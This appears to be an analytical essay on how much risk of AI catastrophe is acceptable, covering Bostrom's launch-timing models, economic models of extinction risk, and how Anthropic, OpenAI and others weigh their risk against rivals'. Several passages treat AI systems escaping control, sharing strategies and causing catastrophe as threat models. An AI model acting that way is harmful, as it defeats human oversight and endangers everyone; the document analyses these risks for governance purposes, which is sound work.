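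An arms agreement or a credible promise of protection might also persuade a threatened government to wait longer, because its tolerance for AI risk comes from its fear of destruction. If its estimate of its risk of destruction fell from 1% to 0.2% a year, it would wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 2%.

That would not make individual leaders patient, because an ordinary person's chance of dying is much higher than humanity's. Bostrom notes that, other things equal, people who are old or ill should prefer an earlier launch. Under Binder's formula, a leader would launch at an AI risk of 37.5% if they had a 6% yearly chance of dying, cared only about living longer, and expected a successful superintelligence to let them live indefinitely.

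## Accepting AI risk to prevent deaths from disease and ageing

For most people alive today, disease and ageing are a far greater danger than asteroids or volcanoes. About 62 million people die each year, and nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, someone who gives weight to preventing those deaths might accept a risk of AI catastrophe many thousands of times higher than the natural risk of extinction.

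Bostrom makes this case in the paper that compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He bases his calculations on a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts people who may live later, including those who will never be born if humanity dies out. The model that counts only humanity's survival leaves out ordinary deaths, because new generations replace the people who die.

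### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's limit for launching at once instead of never comes from a simple comparison of lifespans. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, which leaves the average person about 40 years without superintelligence. The 1,400 years after a successful launch assume that everyone would stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, with roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If a launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

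$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

The limit hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years. It would still be 90% if success gave people 400 years. Whether superintelligence cures ageing at all matters much more. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom doesn't offer 97% as an acceptable risk, because it applies only if the alternative is never launching.

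### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, people who wait face a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so they live another 40 years on average. The table applies his formula to several starting levels of AI risk. Each column assumes safety research removes a different share of the remaining risk every year.

| AI risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
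|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Fast progress shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the work, and very slow progress can make waiting pointless. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so under the model, it is best to launch immediately.

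The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for the next few years. About 170,000 of the world's eight billion people die each day, so fewer than 0.8% die each year. The model's figure is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most real deaths come in old age. This makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. With the actual death rate and a 10% yearly fall in AI risk, the risk at which people should launch drops from 19% to about 6%. For a long wait, the right threshold is somewhere between the two, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

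He also considers how people value their years. Someone who discounts the future gives less weight to later years of life. This reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely affects the next few years, so it favours waiting. If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner. It can even make discounting favour an earlier launch, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon.

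Diminishing returns to longer life shift the balance back towards waiting. Ten extra years mean more to someone who expects 30 than to someone who expects 1,390, and few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
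|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also adding diminishing returns to longer life | 8.4 years | 21% |

In this example, even an infinitely good life after the launch would raise the acceptable risk to only 34%, because a failed launch would lose that life too. The adjustment for diminishing returns is the least certain, because Bostrom takes it from health economics, which has no data on people with centuries left to live.

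### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases because he expects safety research to speed up once the system exists and slow down later. Nobody can yet build the system in the first phase, while in the second, developers have it but hold back from full deployment. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months of the second phase, when researchers could also use the system to help with their work, and would stay fast for perhaps another year.

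Under his assumptions about mortality, when the AI risk is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. Researchers studying a finished system might achieve this easily at first but not later. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after reaching full capability is therefore a few months or years. If the person in charge can also choose how fast to reach full capability, it is often best to get there faster and then pause.

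The advice assumes that a finished system would make safety research much faster, and that somebody will be able to pause when the time comes, although Bostrom himself says that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of each other. A developer that speeds up now and then can't pause will have taken the extra risk without getting the benefit.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best policy is then to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. These tests reliably detect only extreme danger, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

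### When AI offers wealth instead of years

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles I. Jones considers a similar gamble, in which a planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same extinction risk every year. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so at some point the planner should switch the AI off. According to Bostrom's summary, the best stopping time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts far more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. Extra wealth may matter little to people who are already rich, but lower mortality gives them more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

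Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much immediate extinction risk a planner should accept for faster growth. They measure the welfare from consumption $C$ as

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where a higher $\theta$ means that extra consumption loses value faster. At $\theta=1$ the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare has a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed.

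Suppose AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3%, and $\theta$ is 1.5, which they consider realistic. Total discounted welfare is then about 66.429 without the AI and 66.615 with a successful one. If a failed launch is worth zero, the break-even risk is

$$1-\frac{66.429}{66.615}\approx0.28\%$$

The gain is tiny because people in the model are already close to the maximum. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. That ratio is very high, and the limits change greatly with a lower one:

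| $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | If today's consumption were 100 times that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.54% |

Growiec and Prettner are right that people who would gain little from more wealth should refuse to take large risks to get it. But the 0.28% figure is much less reliable than it looks, because it depends on an assumption about how bad life can get before death is preferable.

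Distant generations also contribute little to the low limit. At a 3% discount rate, everything more than 196 years from now carries about 0.28% of the total weight. The same planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause human extinction, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over.

### People alive now and people who come later

Bostrom (2003) gave future people far more weight in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars, and that ten billion people could live around each of them. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction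 loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so on this reasoning cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

That figure ignores other things that might destroy humanity during the wait. At Ord's natural extinction rate, waiting 10,000 years would cancel out the percentage point gained. If war and engineered disease add a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would cancel it out. So even someone who counts every future person shouldn't wait millions of years, and should use the model of humanity's survival to set the limit on AI risk. At that hazard, and with AI risk falling by about a tenth each year, the limit is about 1%. It is 19% if only the lifespans of people alive today are counted.

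The 2003 paper already noted that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because existing people have to survive long enough to benefit. The newer paper works out that case in detail, so the two are consistent but differ in which view Bostrom chose to write about.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that choice reckless. He thinks Bostrom's statement that his analysis excludes future generations is a "deniability clause", letting Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers act on it. The worry is reasonable, because people can remember a line about surgery more easily than the assumption behind it. But it concerns how people will use the paper, and the arithmetic could still be right for anyone who shares the assumption.

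Bostrom has told other critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may deserve some weight within a broader moral outlook. He also notes that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist, and this seems right. Governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, which would make no sense if they cared only about people alive today.

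Even modest concern for the future changes the result substantially. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Someone can therefore care mostly about people alive now and still reject most of the risk that the person-affecting model allows.

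Häggström also objects that the model measures only how long and how well people live, though many also want other things. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The Australian survey by Noetel's team partly supports him. Half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for twenty more years of life and a solution to climate change, while Bostrom's formula would allow a 33% risk for the twenty years alone. People may not believe such offers, but a gap that wide suggests that many don't judge catastrophes by their effect on average life expectancy.

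The paper does consider people's love for their families. A grandmother might want superintelligence launched later for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it launched earlier for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about generations not yet born, who have no opposing wish to cancel out his concern for them. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

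### Who gains and who dies

Average life expectancy doesn't measure how the extra years are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. One critic points out that the simple formula would then approve a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the remaining 3% each lived another 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that mass murder, whatever it did to the average. It is fairer if everyone faces the same risk beforehand, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

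The calculation also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only a tenth of the survivors got it and the rest lived another 40 years, the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred got it, the limit would be 25%, and the other 99 would have taken that risk without gaining any extra years of life.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for launching advanced AI early, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait for a safer system. This is a serious objection to the view that delay does no harm, but it holds only if those people would receive the treatments AI makes possible. A poor person who could never get them would do better to wait or to oppose the launch.

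Bostrom also considers the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life. This view would give more weight to the young, who have more to lose from a catastrophe, and so would favour a later launch. He rejects it because a successful launch would remove much of what makes extreme old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, though it also suggests that they would be reluctant to gamble with the time they have.

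### Slower routes to longer life

Researchers might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with narrower AI systems that pose less danger. In the example with 10% yearly safety progress, if medicine doubled the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80, the acceptable AI risk would fall from 19% to 10%. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would grow from about 9 years to 15.

Bostrom accepts that medical progress could justify a longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch as much as 50 years from now, because most people could expect to survive the wait. He also models a sudden fall in mortality just before the launch. With a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the optimal pause only moderately, because most of the safety gains come early and people still want the better life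 soon. With less discounting, some of the optimal pauses become much longer.

Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, which makes an early launch look like the only hope for people alive today. They also mention cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replies that anti-ageing research has moved slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he sees as another reason to pause late instead of early. However, if those weaker systems proved good at extending life, people would have less to gain from risking the launch of superintelligence.

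## Judging a developer by what it adds to its rivals' risk

The calculations about war, disease and ageing treat the launch of superintelligence as one decision, but several companies are trying to build it and none of them controls the others. A company that cancels a dangerous system may therefore remove little of the danger, because a rival may release a similar one a few months later. Several companies' safety policies account for this by letting them consider how much their own systems add to the risk that rivals already create.

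### Why a careful company might keep going

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, makes the case on collective action grounds, since the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thinks this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also calls building it too fast reckless.

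Whether staying in the race lowers the total risk depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. A careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 10% chance, and each company is equally likely to be first. The total risk is then 6%, and it rises to 10% if the careful company withdraws.

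Now suppose that each system can cause a catastrophe on its own, whichever comes first. With both companies in the race, the total risk is

$$1-(0.98\times0.90)=11.8\%$$

and the careful company would reduce it to 10% by leaving. Staying helps only if the company makes its rival safer, for example by publishing safety research or persuading governments to regulate. Let $a$ be the careful company's risk, $b$ the rival's risk if the careful company leaves, and $b'$ the rival's risk if it stays. Staying lowers the total when

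$$(1-a)(1-b')>1-b$$

In the example, $b'$ has to be below about 8.2%, so the careful company must remove nearly a fifth of its rival's risk.

That might be possible. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence because he is describing his own strategy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also induces others to race towards superintelligence. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the extra competition raises a rival's risk, but in the first calculation, an increase from 10% to 18% would eliminate the benefit of staying.

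Even if a careful company should stay in the race, it could keep the strictest safeguards it can rather than weaken them to match a rival's. The argument for staying supports weaker safeguards only where strict ones are so slow or expensive that the company would fall behind. That may be true of protecting a model from foreign intelligence services. It is harder to believe of refusing to help people make known biological weapons, and Anthropic promises to keep its protections against giving such help whatever its rivals do.

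### How Anthropic's promise changed

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, traces how such clauses spread. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

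In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause that no longer required an emergency or a government's involvement in the decision. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act.

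The broader clause was still in force when Anthropic issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). That document opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later GovAI article by Williams and Freund, says the exception was in a footnote. Many readers took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

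Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged behind. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

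Companies know little about how safe their rivals are, and the two policies treat that uncertainty differently. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its stronger safeguards unless it had evidence that a rival was worse. Under the new one, it can keep weaker safeguards until it has evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind. If everyone knew exactly how safe each company was, the two policies might produce the same safeguards.

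Anthropic's own promises differ most from its recommendations for all developers when AI automates AI research. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. At that point, it recommends that any developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

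At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, record and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

### When Anthropic may point to its rivals

In version 3.4, *marginal risk analysis* means arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is a problem because every company can treat the others' risks as unavoidable, even though the companies could avoid all of them by acting together.

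Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a cancer that all of them helped to cause.

Anthropic does attach conditions to the argument. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, the report must cover four more subjects:

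- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Anthropic doesn't define a major role, so the executives probably have some say over whether their decision goes to the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the models add little to the total risk.

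These rules would make the argument public, but Anthropic could still release a system at any level of absolute risk if it had the necessary approvals.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have relied on rivals' risk for the models it had in the summer of 2026. The case on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight claims, none of which is a comparison with competitors. Two of them are that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

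The nonprofit evaluator METR checked a different part of the report, with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. A company that can show its models pose a low catastrophic risk doesn't need to justify that risk by comparing itself with its rivals.

However, METR also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

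On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document on its newest released model, dated the day before, said that this model had probably not met it. Anthropic's main promises about competitors depend on this threshold.

### A promise that one careless rival can cancel

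Those promises are in an appendix to the policy. "Highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
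| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

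The table leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that its system is safe. If even one careless rival is nearly level with Anthropic, Anthropic is no longer bound by either promise to delay.

That is roughly how Amodei describes the present race. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, meeting the threshold in November probably didn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

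Amodei nevertheless announced at the end of November that Anthropic had put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to the appendix, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The decision is good evidence that a company can slow down in a close race without waiting for its rivals, but not much evidence about whether a company could stop for years.

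### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 compared risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI had the most detailed conditions. Its April 2025 framework lets it reduce its own safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

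The requirement to stay more protective stops OpenAI from simply matching a rival's safeguards, but it still ties OpenAI's safeguards to the weakest developer's. If a rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet the requirement with only slightly more. Protection therefore depends mainly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the view that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept the option of adjusting security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

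This reasoning is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a thief gains nothing from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free. The reasoning is weaker if a rival's model is only easier to steal, because a second poorly guarded company gives thieves another chance.

Meta's risk thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not happen without it. Taken literally, this test could allow two companies to release equally dangerous models without either being at fault, because if either model would be enough for an attacker, neither uniquely enables the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

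Microsoft and Amazon compare how much a model would help an attacker with how much other available tools already do. Microsoft explicitly counts models that anyone can download among those tools, but it is unclear from Amazon's wording whether other companies' models count.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is ambiguous about whether a company may judge its model by the risk it adds to that from rivals' models. Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair in drafting the code, read it as permitting a comparison with open models when a company decides how well to protect its model from theft. They find it less clear whether a company may also relax safety measures, such as blocking dangerous requests, because a competitor's are weaker.

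The code has a separate category of "similarly safe or safer models", for which developers may do less assessment. These models are compared with a model whose risk is already acceptable, so the category doesn't allow developers to copy a dangerous rival. It resembles the railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as a good existing one.

### What a company would have to know

OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's earlier one, depends on the factual claim that a company can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without meaningfully increasing total risk. Williams and colleagues give three steps for checking this claim.

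The company first has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival's announcements are a poor substitute for testing, because the rival may exaggerate what its model can do or use tests that aren't comparable.

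The company also has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It can't see many of them from outside, and a rival's different training method may work just as well as its own. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

Finally, the company has to decide which safeguards it can relax, and by how much, without meaningfully increasing total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to make that decision.

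If a company has a 90% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and the errors are independent, it will be right at all three only 73% of the time. Competition makes it more tempting to overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake gives the company a reason to lower its own safeguards. If it makes the opposite mistakes, it keeps its safeguards and perhaps loses some money.

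Better information about rivals would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. But companies have reasons for secrecy. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company redacted much of METR's assessment of its research pace, partly because the details could help others go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions also make it harder for rivals to judge how close Anthropic is to a dangerous capability.

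### Misuse and the second unsafe model

Even if the company gets all the facts about its rival right, Williams and colleagues say that matching the rival leaves total risk from deliberate misuse unchanged only under three conditions. Attackers must know about the rival's unsafe model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers regard the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

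An example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose 100 groups want to build a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success with help from an unguarded model and no chance without one. The rival's model is already unguarded, and the company is considering dropping its own safeguards.

| Situation | Expected successes with the company's safeguards | Expected successes without them |
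|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups can use the rival's model, and a second model adds nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only 40 groups know about the rival's model or can run it | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All 100 groups can use the rival's model, and using both raises the chance of success to 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Total risk stays the same only in the top row. The middle row is plausible if the company's chatbot is famous and the rival's model is obscure, or if running the rival's model takes expensive computers and technical skill. The bottom row is plausible because one model may be better at planning and another at laboratory work.

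Companies could reasonably reply that the top row is sometimes close to the truth. A well-funded group of experts will probably find the most useful model and learn to run it, so one more unguarded model may help them little if it can't do anything new. But most of the people that safeguards stop are probably less capable than those experts, and the company would be removing the safeguards for everyone.

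### Accidents and loss of control

The conditions for misuse don't apply to accidents, because accidents don't involve an attacker choosing between models. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts. If an unguarded model causes one such death per million users, a rival with ten million users would cause ten expected deaths. A company with another hundred million users that drops its safeguards to the same level would add a hundred expected deaths, regardless of how many the rival causes.

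Loss of control follows the same pattern at a much larger scale. Suppose a rival's system has a 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, while the company's safeguards keep its own risk at 0.1%. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 1.1%. If the company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to about 2%.

In general, when rivals together create a risk of $b$, an independent system with a risk of $a$ adds

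$$a(1-b)$$

If $b$ is 10%, the company's marginal risk is still 90% of its absolute risk. So for independent accidents, comparing a system with its rivals gives almost no reason to tolerate more danger from it. Marginal risk is much lower than absolute risk only when the rivals are already very likely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

The risks may not be independent. Companies train their models in similar ways, and a hidden flaw in a common method could make all the models fail together. In the extreme case, two systems would escape in exactly the same circumstances, so the second would add nothing to the probability of catastrophe. A company that relied on this argument would have to show that its system has the same flaws as its rival's, which would do little to reassure people.

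Several systems could also be more dangerous together than separately. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. That remains speculative, but a second system adds risk even if the systems don't interact in these ways.

### Whether candour makes up for a weaker promise

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers who criticised comparisons with rivals, write that their first reaction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was rather negative, because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, particularly because of the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals. They think both make the company more transparent. The reports also cover some models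 that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released.

They are less worried about the loss of the promise than they might be, partly because it was always conditional and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in the company's view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which they prefer.

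Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in a blog post. He stresses how much effort Anthropic's existing protections took, and says that the strictest security standard under discussion, level 5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, isn't currently possible. Promising to reach that level before going further would in effect mean promising to stop. A supporter of a fixed ceiling would say that stopping is right when nobody can make a system safe. Karnofsky's point is therefore a good reason to describe the promise honestly, but it doesn't show that the risk of going ahead is acceptable.

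Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The November announcement gives this argument some support, because Anthropic relied on forecasts to say it had met the threshold and didn't wait until its newest released model had clearly done so. But it said so in a document that warns investors about risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

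Williams and Freund still see serious gaps. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Other companies may copy Anthropic's weaker promises but not its new reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

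They also say that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its record on this is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, says the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its promises to slow down or stop, and for sharing a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

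Amodei has since asked for stronger rules. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable, and he wants states to remain free to demand more than federal law does. This follows from the collective-action argument, since a rule that binds every developer removes the excuse that a rival would have gone ahead anyway. He proposes no numerical thresholds.

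In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that domestic rules would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

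Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland agree that a rival's behaviour affects how much risk is worth taking, but Lifland would first find out whether the rival can be persuaded to change. Until somebody seriously tries to persuade rivals, it is hard to know how much of the risk they create is unavoidable.

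## Whether AI would end a temporary period of danger

Some people would accept a dangerous AI launch even if there were no rival developers, because they expect superintelligence to protect the world from war and engineered disease. Their argument requires that existential risk from causes other than AI is high now and that AI would permanently reduce it to a low level.

### How large the other dangers are

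The best-known high estimate is Ord's. In *The Precipice*, he puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10. His other large figures are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers combined, including nanotechnology. He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

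If the AI risk is independent of the rest, these totals imply a non-AI risk of

$$1-\frac{5/6}{9/10}\approx7.4\%$$

per century, or about 0.08% a year. The separate figures add up to nearly 9%, because Ord rounds them. Either way, the result is close to the 0.1% yearly hazard in the earlier examples of when to launch. But more than half of it comes from unforeseen or miscellaneous dangers, and nobody can say how well AI would protect people from a danger they haven't thought of.

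Other estimates vary enormously. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a public database. For engineered pandemics over a century, they range from Ord's 3% to 0.0002% from James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, who cautions against taking his number very seriously. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. They gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI a 5% chance each of causing it, though few people today would rate the two as equally likely. Aird warns that the estimates are not very independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers.

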